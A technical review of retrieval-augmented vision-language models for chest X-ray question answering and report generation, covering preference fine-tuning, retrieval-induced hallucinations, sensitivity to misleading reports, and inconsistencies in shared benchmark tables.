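A well-chosen report can still mislead a model. RULE, MMed-RAG, MCRAG and HeteroRAG therefore train the VLM with preference fine-tuning, which uses pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. RULE and MMed-RAG use direct preference optimization (DPO). For an input $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

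$$\mathcal L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct answer is "no", but a retrieved report mentions an effusion and the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If training lowers the probability of "yes" to 40% and raises that of "no" to 60%, the loss falls to 0.25 with $\beta=1$.

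The systems differ mainly in how they choose the pairs. The table shows the number of pairs for radiology questions.

| System | Cases selected | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What the pair teaches | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | Right without reports, wrong with them | The correct answer | The wrong answer given with reports | Resist misleading reports | 2,685 |
| MMed-RAG | Right with reports, even when an unrelated image replaces the X-ray | The correct answer, with the real X-ray | The same answer, with the unrelated image | Use the image | 1,612 |
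| MMed-RAG | Wrong without reports, right with them | The correct answer | The wrong answer given without reports | Use helpful reports | 1,989 |
| MMed-RAG | Right without reports, wrong with them | The correct answer | The wrong answer given with reports | Resist misleading reports | 1,235 |

All of RULE's pairs come from cases where the reports did harm. A model trained only on these could learn to ignore useful reports too. MMed-RAG's second type of pair counteracts this by rewarding the model for using reports that help.

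MMed-RAG's first type of preference pair is unusual because the preferred and rejected answers can be the same. To build it, Xia and colleagues find the image least similar to the X-ray and add heavy noise, but keep the reports retrieved for the original X-ray. If the model still answers correctly, the answer must have come from the reports. Training then makes that answer less likely with the unrelated image than with the real one. Xia and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that this increases the image's influence on the output if the model previously made little use of the image. Influence here means how strongly the output responds to changes in the image, so a model could improve on this measure and still misread the X-ray.

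RULE and MMed-RAG use retrieval, but they also change the VLM's weights through preference fine-tuning. Their training questions come from the training portions of IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, and GPT-4 wrote them in the same way as the test questions. The model can learn the style of the questions and how often the answer is yes, as well as when to trust a report. VCD, DoLa and OPERA leave the weights unchanged, so if RULE does better than one of them, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from retrieval. A useful control would be to train the same model on the same questions without retrieved reports.

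### Showing the model the similar images

A model that receives only the reports of similar cases cannot see how those cases differ from the new one. Visual RAG, from *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also gives the model their images. The prompt contains five retrieved X-rays, each with its report, followed by the new X-ray and the question.

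Chu and colleagues evaluated it by entity probing, which asks yes-or-no questions about one disease at a time. Software extracted the diseases named in the reference reports, and the language model Llama-2 7B classified whether the patient had them, based on each report. This produced 9,411 questions from MIMIC-CXR about 385 terms. The table shows results for RadFM, a medical VLM that can process several images at once. The last column gives the F1 calculated from the precision and recall in the same row.

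| Input besides the new X-ray | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Calculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.1 | 20.6 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Five reports | 76.0 | 94.3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Five reports and images | 77.0 | 92.0 | 72.1 | 83.8 |
| Five reports and images, after further training | 79.0 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 85.0 |

With Visual RAG, RadFM missed far fewer diseases but reported more that were absent. If the figures pool all the questions, then for every 100 diseases present, RadFM alone detected 21 and falsely reported about 2, while RadFM with Visual RAG detected 92 and falsely reported about 27. Chu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in hallucinations because they focus on F1, but the model hallucinated many more findings. Much of the change could come from the model answering yes more often.

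The benefit of adding the images is also uncertain. Reported F1 rose from 71.1 to 72.1, but the reported F1 scores for retrieval are lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible if all three come from the same counts. The researchers may have averaged F1 over groups of questions. When F1 is calculated directly from precision and recall, it is slightly higher with the reports alone.

The further training used three tasks: identifying which of several images matches a text, describing one image among several, and answering questions with retrieved cases in the prompt. It also allowed LLaVA, which normally handles one image at a time, to use retrieved images. Recall rose from 47.5% without retrieval to 94.4% with three retrieved cases, while precision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. LLaVA's false findings therefore rose from about 2 to 11 for every 100 diseases present, which is a better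 trade-off than RadFM's. However, retrieval may not explain all of the improvement, because the new version had been trained to answer questions about diseases and the original had only been trained to write reports.

Chu and colleagues also used entity probing to correct reports. Software listed the diseases mentioned in a draft report and in the reports of similar cases, and the VLM answered a question about each one. Llama 3.1 70B then rewrote the draft to agree with the answers. RadGraph F1 rose from 16.3 to 19.4. Asking about diseases from similar cases can recover findings the draft missed, but if the VLM wrongly answered yes, the rewrite would add another patient's disease to the report. RadGraph F1 doesn't measure how often this error happened.

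### Adding textbooks and guidelines

Past reports describe findings but rarely explain them. HeteroRAG (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) combines such reports with medical knowledge from other sources. Its collection has 1.1 million pairs of radiology images and reports, along with research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a graph of medical terms.

An X-ray can be used to search for similar reports but works poorly for searching textbooks, so HeteroRAG trains a model to write separate search queries for each source. For the training data, a larger VLM, Lingshu-32B, wrote six queries per source for each question and judged whether the retrieved documents supported the correct answer. Its judgments matched those of medical researchers in 83.6% of 500 cases. HeteroRAG then applies preference fine-tuning like MMed-RAG's, with pairs that cover reports, documents and both together.

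Chen and colleagues tested HeteroRAG on Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM. All the retrieval methods they compared had access to the same reports and used the same kind of retriever. The table shows accuracy on VQA-RAD and scores for generated reports. BLEU is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4.

| Method | VQA-RAD accuracy | MIMIC-CXR: BLEU | MIMIC-CXR: RaTEScore | IU-Xray: BLEU | IU-Xray: RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
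| Original model | 72.79 | 10.31 | 53.30 | 18.50 | 57.95 |
| Beam search | 73.16 | 10.46 | 50.02 | 24.35 | 65.31 |
| VCD | 71.69 | 11.49 | 53.44 | 21.50 | 63.03 |
| DoLa | 76.47 | 10.05 | 52.99 | 18.85 | 58.01 |
| FactMM-RAG | 76.84 | 16.94 | 56.86 | 22.74 | 60.70 |
| HeteroRAG | 81.99 | 20.49 | 60.73 | 27.88 | 65.92 |

HeteroRAG had the best score in every column. Its gain on VQA-RAD is about 25 questions out of what appear to be 272. The results on MIMIC-CXR are the clearest evidence for retrieval, since none of the decoding methods scored nearly as high. But on IU-Xray, beam search achieved 92% of HeteroRAG's gain in RaTEScore without retrieved text or training. None of these scores counts false findings separately.

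The separate contributions of the reports and documents are also unclear. On OMVQA-Rad, a set of radiology questions that HeteroRAG had not trained on, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.4% with both sources. It was 75.1% without the reports and 74.2% without the documents, so neither source helped much alone. Removing only the textbooks from the documents lowered accuracy to 75.2%, almost as much as removing all the documents. The reports and documents may complement each other, but training may also have made the model rely on having both, so that it did worse when one was missing. Training a separate model with each source would distinguish between these explanations.

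## When does retrieval put false findings into a report?

A generated finding is a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appears in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's own reference report. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, a small study from September 2026, adding reports of similar cases doubled the model's CheXbert F1, but 76% of the resulting reports contained a retrieval-induced hallucination.

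### The same X-rays with three different prompts

The researchers took 500 studies from MIMIC-CXR, searched 400 of them for similar cases and tested on the other 100. No patient was in both groups. They used LLaVA-1.5 without further training and had it write three reports for each X-ray, each from a different prompt. The first prompt contained only the image. The second added the reports of the three X-rays that BiomedCLIP selected as most similar. The third instead added three mismatched reports, chosen because they described different diseases from the patient's.

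CheXbert then labelled the generated, retrieved and reference reports. The researchers counted a finding only if CheXbert marked it as present, not as uncertain.

| Reports in the prompt | Reports with an unsupported finding | Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination | Omission rate | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.201 |
| Similar cases | 80% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.402 |
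| Mismatched cases | 98% | 98% | 0.78 | 0.043 |

Retrieving similar cases clearly improved LLaVA-1.5's F1, but it also raised the share of reports with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. The model misses most findings when it has only the image, and retrieval recovered at least one missed finding in 55 of the 100 studies.

The model correctly reported no disease on one disease-free X-ray when it had only the image. When the prompt also included similar cases, it added a lung lesion from another patient's report. With mismatched cases, it added six false findings.

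### Copying or coincidence?

The 0% in the table's first row is true by definition, because that prompt contained no reports to copy from. For a more useful baseline, the researchers compared the reports written from the image alone with the retrieved reports the model would have received. An unsupported finding appeared in both in 18% of cases, so chance overlap doesn't explain most of the 76%.

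However, this control may underestimate how often findings match by chance, because reports written from the image alone mention few findings that could match. A stricter control would compare the reports written with retrieval to cases retrieved for a different patient.

The wording of the generated reports is more direct evidence of copying. With similar cases in the prompt, 95% of the reports contained at least eight consecutive words that were in a retrieved report but not in the reference report. With mismatched cases, all of the reports did. The longest copied passage in a report had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70.

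No report written from the image alone contained such a passage. But a general-purpose model rarely writes like a radiologist and would seldom reproduce even a stock phrase, which weakens the comparison. Some of the copied text could therefore be routine sentences about normal anatomy. The paper's examples, however, are clearly specific to individual patients. They include the position of a PICC line's tip, a large goitre (an enlarged thyroid) known from an earlier CT scan, and a missing right breast. CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so the 76% does not include errors like these.

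### Why normal X-rays retrieve abnormal reports

For 24 of the 28 test X-rays without disease, at least one of the three retrieved cases was abnormal. The researchers attribute this to the retriever, whose similarity scores mostly reflect anatomy and how the image was taken. This leaves healthy patients the most exposed to false findings, which can lead to unnecessary scans and referrals.

The mix of cases in the collection probably matters as much. If 28% of the searchable studies were normal, as in the test set, three randomly chosen reports would all be normal only about 2% of the time ($0.28^3\approx0.02$). The retriever returned three normal reports for 4 of 28 X-rays, or 14%, and the single most similar case was normal for 13 of the 28. It therefore distinguished healthy from sick patients to some extent, but not enough to make up for a collection of mostly abnormal cases. For all three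 reports to be normal 90% of the time, each would need to be normal about 97% of the time.

A hospital could add more normal studies to the collection or retrieve fewer reports, but with either change, the prompt for a patient who is ill would less often include a case with the same disease. Even in this experiment, the system retrieved a case with a matching disease for only 55 of the 72 abnormal X-rays.

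### Filtering by similarity or by disease

Discarding retrieved reports with low similarity scores would not have worked as a safeguard here. The researchers divided the 100 studies into four equal groups by the similarity of the closest case. From the least to the most similar group, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. The closest case always scored between 0.860 and 0.979, so nearly every retrieved X-ray looked similar to the new one.

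The paper tested one retriever on 100 studies from only 27 patients, which is too little evidence to conclude, as it does, that filters based on embedding similarity cannot work. A retriever trained to match clinical findings, like FactMM-RAG's, might produce more useful scores.

The researchers also tried filtering by disease. If $A$ is the set of findings in the patient's reference report and $B$ the set in a retrieved report, their agreement is

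$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose the patient has an effusion and edema, and a retrieved report describes an effusion and an enlarged heart. They share one of the three findings, so $J=1/3$. A filter with a minimum $J$ of 0.2 would keep the report, and one with a minimum of 0.4 would discard it.

| Filter | Reports kept per X-ray | Unsupported findings in them | Reference findings covered | Normal X-rays left with no abnormal report |
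|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| $J\ge0.2$ | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| $J\ge0.4$ | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the filter removed 61% of the unsupported findings without reducing coverage of the true ones. Keeping only the most similar report removed slightly fewer unsupported findings and cut coverage of the true ones by almost half.

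These results show the most that such a filter could achieve, because it used labels from the patient's real report, which does not exist when a system is in use. Coverage stayed the same largely because of how it is defined. A low threshold mostly removes reports that share no finding with the patient's, and those reports add nothing to coverage. The researchers also only counted findings in the reports that passed the filter and did not have the model write new reports with them.

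In practice, software would have to predict the diseases from the X-ray. When the researchers used the findings in LLaVA-1.5's own image-only report, coverage fell to 16%, because that report had left out so much. They recommend using a dedicated chest X-ray classifier instead.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AR-RRG*, built a system along these lines, with a trained detector that marks abnormal regions. The system looks for a past report whose findings match the predicted ones exactly. If there is none, it accepts a report that contains the predicted findings and others, which can introduce false findings. It also retrieves three descriptive sentences for each marked region.

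On MIMIC-CXR, fourteen-label CheXbert F1 was 0.543 when the language model received only the detector's findings, 0.548 when it also received a matching report, and 0.526 when it received retrieved sentences as well. Adding the sentences nearly doubled BLEU-4, from 0.040 to 0.078, so the output read more like a radiologist's report but was slightly less accurate about disease.

The system then adds any finding present in more than six of the ten most similar cases, to catch diseases the detector missed. This raised F1 to 0.582 and added a net 1,087 correct labels and 625 false ones. For consolidation, it added 11 correct labels and 33 false ones. A finding that is common among similar patients may be a reasonable guess, but how common it is among them is not evidence that this patient has it.

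### Do stronger models resist misleading text?

Models newer than LLaVA-1.5, which is small and dates from 2023, can also be misled by reports that contradict the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR were normal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both 83% accurate when given the X-ray and the patient's own report. Their accuracy fell to 18% and 17%, respectively, when the report came instead from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

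This test is harsher than retrieval because the prompt presented the text as the patient's own. Relying on the text was also fairly reasonable, since the two models were only 67% and 68% accurate from the image alone. A prompt that labels the text as another patient's might produce fewer errors.

Irrelevant text reduced accuracy much less in the stronger models. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports, mostly on other parts of the body, such as a brain MRI or a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. However, retrieval supplies reports about the same part of the body and often about the same diseases, which are harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

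In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 240 X-rays. Each model had to choose one of twelve labels. To the cases that a model got right from the image alone, they added text that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a particular wrong finding. On average, a misleading earlier report changed 60.9% of the correct answers, and a misleading preliminary note changed 78.1%. When the note changed an answer, the model chose the suggested finding 85.3% of the time.

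Some of these changes reflect unstable answers. The patient's genuine earlier report also changed 28.1% of the correct answers, and no model got more than 36% of the cases right from the image alone, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But the genuine preliminary note changed only 13.3% of them, so the effect of the misleading note is hard to attribute to instability.

Adding another patient's X-ray without any text changed 35.7% of correct answers, but only 18.0% of the changed answers matched the finding in the added image. So in a system like Visual RAG, which supplies both images and reports, copied findings are more likely to come from the reports than from the images.

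Prompt instructions help if they are specific enough. Telling the model to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference in either study. Lee and colleagues then told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image when the text disagreed with it. With this instruction, misleading earlier reports changed 37.0% of its correct answers, down from 54.8%, and misleading notes changed 41.1%, down from 76.7%. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the instruction also made the model ignore correct text.

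### What RULE and MMed-RAG measured

RULE and MMed-RAG both measured errors caused by retrieval before training models to resist them. In RULE, Xia and colleagues call an error "over-reliance" if the model answered correctly without retrieved reports but wrongly with them. These errors made up 47.42% of LLaVA-Med 1.5's errors on IU-Xray and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR.

Combining these shares with the paper's accuracy figures gives an estimate of how many answers retrieval made wrong and how many it corrected. The last two rows assume that all the figures come from the same test.

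| | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 75.47% | 75.79% |
| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 77.15% | 67.35% |
| Share of errors due to over-reliance | 47.42% | 58.69% |
| Answers spoiled, per 100 questions | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| Answers corrected, per 100 questions | 12.5 | 10.7 |

On IU-Xray, retrieval raised accuracy by less than two points, although it changed the outcome of almost a quarter of the questions. On MIMIC-CXR, it turned nearly twice as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Xia and colleagues suggest that the long reports in MIMIC-CXR confuse the model. When they used their statistical test to choose how many reports to retrieve, accuracy on MIMIC-CXR rose to 76.54%, barely above the result without retrieval.

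Preference fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of misleading reports, was more effective. It reduced RULE's error rate by an average of 42.9% and its over-reliance rate by 47.3%.

For MMed-RAG, Xia and colleagues ran two tests with LLaVA-Med 1.5 on eye images. In one, they replaced the original image with a very noisy one that had a different correct answer, and selected the questions the model then got wrong. After they added reports retrieved for the original image, the model answered 55.08% of these questions correctly, although it no longer had that image. Fine-tuning lowered the figure to 28.19%. The 55.08% is hard to interpret without a control, because the questions had yes-or-no answers and random guessing would get about half of them right. Adding unrelated reports would have shown how many answers change even when the reports are irrelevant.

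The other test measured interference from wrong reports, which fell from 43.31% to 8.38% after fine-tuning. The paper describes the 43.31% both as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong and as a share of errors. The second definition fits better with the RULE paper, where over-reliance caused 47.44% of errors on the same collection. The reduction is large under either definition, but the two imply very different numbers of correct answers that became wrong.

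### Would the training work at a new hospital?

RULE and MMed-RAG trained and tested their models on the same collections, so it is unclear whether the models learned to check a retrieved report against the image or learned how often the retriever's reports are right. Checking against the image should be useful anywhere, but knowing how often the reports were right in these collections would not help at a hospital with longer reports, sicker patients or different wording.

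The HeteroRAG paper has the closest test of this. Chen and colleagues applied both methods to another model, Lingshu-7B, and included three question sets with no training portion. The table shows accuracy.

| Questions | No retrieval | RULE | MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 74.92 | 74.67 | 76.33 |
| Eye images | 80.83 | 79.50 | 79.08 |
| Pathology | 49.27 | 60.35 | 67.35 |

Neither method helped much on radiology, and both slightly lowered accuracy on eye images. The large gains on pathology may have little to do with retrieval, since DoLa reached 66.76 on the same questions without using any reports. Chen and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and they changed the questions but not the collection of reports, so their table is only partial evidence of what would happen at a new hospital.

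*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a test of a different retrieval method on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. CheXbert F1 was 0.0985 for the base model, 0.0712 for the full method and 0.0485 for the method without retrieval. The full method produced fewer false findings than the base model, but all three F1 scores are very low, and with 22 cases, changing a few labels could change the order of the scores.

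When the researchers gave the system the true diagnoses instead of its own predictions, F1 rose to 0.4621, so errors in predicting the disease caused much of the problem at the new hospital. A filter that selects reports by predicted disease would depend on similar predictions and could fail just when the retrieved reports are least suitable.

A hospital that cannot afford to train a model might instead put the closest of its own past reports in the prompt. *When Retrieval Hurts* warns that this cheap option may be the most dangerous, because a collection of a few hundred reports is less likely to contain a good match. That is plausible, but the paper does not test collections of different sizes.

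Before using any of these systems, a hospital could repeat the three-prompt experiment on its own X-rays, including many normal ones. A model that has learned to check the reports it is given against the image should produce only a few more false findings with mismatched reports than with none.

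## Which method wins the standard comparison, and can the table be trusted?

Several papers on medical retrieval share one table of results, in which methods that retrieve past reports mostly score well above VCD, DoLa and OPERA. The table gives accuracy on yes-or-no questions and BLEU for generated reports, and every method in it runs on LLaVA-Med 1.5. Chen and colleagues describe MedDr as a retrieval strategy that adds reports only when the model answers.

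| Method | IU-Xray: accuracy | MIMIC-CXR: accuracy | IU-Xray: BLEU | MIMIC-CXR: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 75.47 | 75.79 | 9.64 | 12.11 |
| Greedy decoding | 76.88 | 82.54 or 78.32 | 11.47 | 16.63 |
| Beam search | 76.91 | 81.56 | 12.10 | 16.97 |
| DoLa | 78.00 | 81.35 | 11.79 | 17.11 |
| OPERA | 70.59 | 69.34 | 10.66 | 15.40 |
| VCD | 68.99 | 70.89 | 10.42 | 15.18 |
| MedDr | 83.33 | 55.16 | 12.37 | 18.59 |
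| FactMM-RAG | 84.51 | 77.58 | 14.70 | 18.71 |
| RULE | 87.84 | 83.92 | 27.53 | 18.61 |
| MMed-RAG | 89.54 | 83.57 | 31.38 | 23.25 |
| MCRAG | 90.12 | 84.91 | 35.02 | 25.81 |

MCRAG comes first in all four columns, and Yang and colleagues describe it as the best across all tasks, but it does not lead on every metric. Its ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR is 15.05, below RULE's 15.96. MMed-RAG's ROUGE-L on the same dataset is 12.34, below the unmodified model's 13.05, although its BLEU is almost twice that of the unmodified model.

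### How the questions were made

Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the yes-or-no questions from radiologists' reports for the RULE project. There are 2,573 questions for the 589 IU-Xray images and 3,470 for the 700 MIMIC-CXR images. A typical question is "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask about the image or the patient, not the report, and removed questions that depended on several images or on the patient's history.

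The answer key is GPT-4's reading of a radiologist's report. The prompt did not require the questions to be about disease, so a wrong yes is not always a hallucinated finding. For example, a model that wrongly answers yes to "Are the lungs clear?" has missed an abnormality.

### One experiment, many tables

Xia and colleagues published the first version of the table in their RULE paper at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2024. Their MMed-RAG paper, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, repeats the results for the unmodified model and the five decoding methods, and adds MedDr, FactMM-RAG and MMed-RAG itself. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues copied the numbers into their MCRAG paper and credited them to MMed-RAG. They left out greedy decoding and beam search, the two simplest baselines, although beam search was more accurate than DoLa on MIMIC-CXR.

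At least two other papers reuse some of the numbers. *Med-VRAgent* (2025), which describes a system in which other models guide and grade LLaVA-Med's answers, repeats the report scores for IU-Xray and adds its own BLEU of 33.45. Jimenez-Pano, Escalante and Hernández-Farías (2026), in *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations*, repeat the accuracy of RULE and MMed-RAG but wrongly label both as results of retrieval without preference fine-tuning. The 87.84% they repeat for RULE on IU-Xray includes that fine-tuning, and RULE's accuracy without it was 78.62%. Someone who reads only the later paper would conclude that adding reports to the prompt raises accuracy by twelve points, but in RULE's own test the gain was three points.

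VCD's 68.99% thus appears in many papers but comes from a single experiment. Groups that ran their own tests got different numbers. *MedAlign* (2025) reports an accuracy of 67.76% for unmodified LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR, eight points below the figure in this table, though it may have used different questions. OPERA lowers accuracy by five to six points in this table, but in MedHEval it raised LLaVA-Med 1.5's accuracy by almost six. Chang and colleagues drew MedHEval's chest X-ray questions from the same two collections used here.

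### What a model scores by always answering no

The table doesn't give the base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, but the RULE paper contains enough information to calculate it. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $A$ the accuracy, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. Missed yes answers make up a share $\pi(1-R)$ of all questions, and false yes answers a share $\pi R(1/P-1)$. Together they are all the errors, $1-A$, so

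$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}.$$

On IU-Xray, RULE has an accuracy of 87.84%, a precision of 75.41% and a recall of 80.79%. The formula gives $0.1216/0.4555\approx0.267$, so the correct answer is yes for 26.7% of the questions. A program that ignored the X-ray and always answered no would be 73.3% accurate. VCD and OPERA score lower than that, and the unmodified model scores only two points higher.

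Results for other models support this estimate. Xia and colleagues also tested several medical VLMs on the IU-Xray questions. MedVInT scored 73.34%, Med-Flamingo 26.74% and RadFM 26.67%. These are almost exactly the scores for always answering no (73.30%) and always answering yes (26.70%). Each model probably gave nearly the same answer every time, or the scoring software interpreted its answers that way. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the strongest general-purpose models in that test, scored 63.25% and 59.73%, which is also lower than the score for always answering no.

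A model that scores below a constant answer may still be useful, since a program that always says no would miss every finding. But accuracy on these questions depends heavily on how often a model says yes. VCD's figures for MIMIC-CXR imply that the correct answer is yes for about 61.5% of the questions, so a bias towards yes can raise accuracy there, although it lowers accuracy on IU-Xray. MedDr's accuracy of 55.16% on MIMIC-CXR is lower than always answering yes would give.

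### Counting the wrong answers

The IU-Xray percentages are precise enough to calculate the answer counts behind them. RULE's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all fit a test with 687 questions whose answer is yes and 1,886 whose answer is no. The same totals also fit the rows for greedy decoding, beam search and VCD to the last decimal place, and DoLa's recall is off by only 0.01. This many close matches would be very unlikely unless all five methods had answered the same full set of questions.

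The papers on the other retrieval methods report only accuracy and F1, so the counts in the last four rows of this table are approximate and were calculated on the assumption that those methods were tested on the same 687 questions.

| Method | Wrong yes, out of 1,886 | Wrong no, out of 687 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 487 | 134 |
| Greedy decoding | 475 | 120 |
| Beam search | 485 | 109 |
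| DoLa | 447 | 119 |
| VCD | 586 | 212 |
| RULE | 181 | 132 |
| MedDr | 193 | 235 |
| FactMM-RAG | 145 | 253 |
| MMed-RAG | 145 | 124 |
| MCRAG | 147 | 107 |

These counts are more informative than the accuracy column. RULE wrongly answered yes 181 times, compared with 487 for the unmodified model, and the two missed almost the same number of questions where yes was correct. If RULE had simply answered yes less often across the board, it would have missed more of these. If most of the questions ask about disease, as the low base rate suggests, RULE hallucinated fewer findings on this test.

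VCD gave more false yes answers than the unmodified model and also missed more true ones. FactMM-RAG and MMed-RAG gave about the same number of false yes answers, but FactMM-RAG missed twice as many true ones. MCRAG has a small lead over MMed-RAG only because it missed fewer true yes answers, since it gave no fewer false ones.

### Figures that do not fit

**OPERA on IU-Xray.** OPERA's published recall is 100%, its precision 44.44% and its accuracy 70.59%. The formula gives a base rate of 23.5% for this row instead of 26.7%. All of its figures fit a test of just 17 questions, with four true positives, five false positives, eight true negatives and no misses:

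$$\frac{4+8}{17}=70.59\%,\qquad \frac{4}{4+5}=44.44\%,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot4}{2\cdot4+5}=61.54\%.$$

Any multiple of these counts, such as 34 or 170 questions, would give the same percentages. The full set of 2,573 questions cannot give 70.59%, because 1,816 correct answers make 70.58% and 1,817 make 70.62%.

OPERA is slow, so the researchers may have run it on a sample. The scoring software may also have recognized only some of its answers. If the sample was 17 questions, OPERA's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 90%, and the row would be no evidence that OPERA does worse than the unmodified model.

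The unmodified model's precision, recall and F1 on IU-Xray fit the full test, but they imply an accuracy of 75.86%, not the reported 75.47%. The difference is ten questions, and it makes every method that the papers compare with this baseline look slightly better.

F1 must lie between precision and recall. For greedy decoding on MIMIC-CXR, the RULE paper gives a precision of 82.68%, a recall of 81.73% and an F1 of 85.98%, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 82.20%. The F1 scores for beam search, DoLa and RULE also exceed both precision and recall. Of the seven MIMIC-CXR rows, only VCD's has an F1 that matches its precision and recall. In the results for eye images, RULE's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall.

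One possible cause is that the researchers averaged precision and recall over the yes and no answers but calculated F1 for the yes answers alone. Averaging all three scores over both groups could explain an F1 that is too low but not one that is too high, because F1 never exceeds the midpoint of precision and recall. The table may also contain copying errors. If DoLa's recall were 91.07% instead of the listed 81.07%, its F1 would be 85.71%, close to the listed 85.73%.

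The RULE paper gives greedy decoding an accuracy of 82.54% on MIMIC-CXR and 78.32% on eye images, while the MMed-RAG paper swaps the two figures. RULE's table lists the eye images before MIMIC-CXR, and MMed-RAG's lists them after. It looks as though someone rearranged the columns for every row except the greedy decoding row. RULE's version is probably right, because its precision and recall for the eye images produce the F1 listed next to the 78.32%.

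This slip affects the comparison more than the others do. MMed-RAG beats greedy decoding on MIMIC-CXR by more than five points with the lower figure, but by only one point with the higher one.

AUROC equals balanced accuracy when it is computed from yes-or-no answers alone. On IU-Xray, the published AUROC for RULE, MMed-RAG and MCRAG is within 0.2 points of the balanced accuracy calculated from the counts above. For the unmodified model, greedy decoding, beam search, DoLa and VCD, AUROC is seven to ten points lower than balanced accuracy (67.46 against 77.3 for the unmodified model). The researchers may have used final answers for the first group and the model's probabilities for the second. If so, the two groups are not comparable on AUROC, and the gap between them looks wider than it is.

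MMed-RAG's BLEU differs from the average of its four components, and on IU-Xray the same is true of every other method except the unmodified model. The table lists a BLEU of 10.42 for VCD and 10.66 for OPERA, but their components average 9.66 and 9.88. The unmodified model scored 9.64, so using the averages reduces VCD's gain from 0.78 to 0.02 and OPERA's from 1.02 to 0.24.

Ordinary mistakes and differences in software could explain all of these problems. The IU-Xray accuracy figures for greedy decoding, beam search, DoLa, VCD and RULE are consistent, but most of the precision, recall and F1 figures for MIMIC-CXR are not.

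### Trained methods against untrained ones

RULE, MMed-RAG and MCRAG fine-tune LLaVA-Med, while the decoding methods leave its weights unchanged. RULE and MMed-RAG also retrieve text at test time from the training portions of the collections they are tested on, so that text comes from the same hospitals and has the same style as the reports used to produce the reference answers.

A hospital with suitable reports to train on could reasonably prefer a trained method, because Xia and colleagues needed only about four hours on four graphics cards to fine-tune LLaVA-Med 1.5.

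A fair comparison of retrieval with decoding tests both methods without further training the VLM. The papers contain enough results for such a comparison. Several come from Jimenez-Pano and colleagues, who kept LLaVA-Med 1.5 fixed and searched for reports using the X-ray, the question, or a learned mixture of the two.

| Method, with the VLM's weights unchanged | IU-Xray: accuracy | MIMIC-CXR: accuracy |
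|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 75.47 | 75.79 |
| Greedy decoding | 76.88 | 82.54 |
| DoLa | 78.00 | 81.35 |
| RULE's retrieval, fixed number of reports | 77.15 | 67.35 |
| RULE's retrieval, number chosen by its statistical test | 78.62 | 76.54 |
| MMed-RAG's retrieval | 84.82 | – |
| Jimenez-Pano and colleagues: search by X-ray | 86.83 | 73.25 |
| Jimenez-Pano and colleagues: search by question | 78.45 | 81.90 |
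| Jimenez-Pano and colleagues: search by both | 76.06 | 82.61 |

Without fine-tuning, RULE matches DoLa on IU-Xray and falls well behind greedy decoding on MIMIC-CXR. Better retrieval can still help a lot. Searching by X-ray reached 86.83% on IU-Xray, a point below the fully trained RULE. But the same kind of search lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR, and the mixed search that did best there barely helped on IU-Xray. No untrained retrieval method in these papers clearly beats greedy decoding on both collections.

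The rows from different papers are only roughly comparable. Jimenez-Pano and colleagues list the same scores for the unmodified model as the RULE paper, so they probably copied that row. Their own runs may use a slightly different set of questions. The choice of retriever also affects accuracy greatly. In the MMed-RAG paper, untrained LLaVA-Med's accuracy on IU-Xray ranged from 72.13% to 84.82% across four retrievers, and two of them gave lower accuracy than no retrieval.

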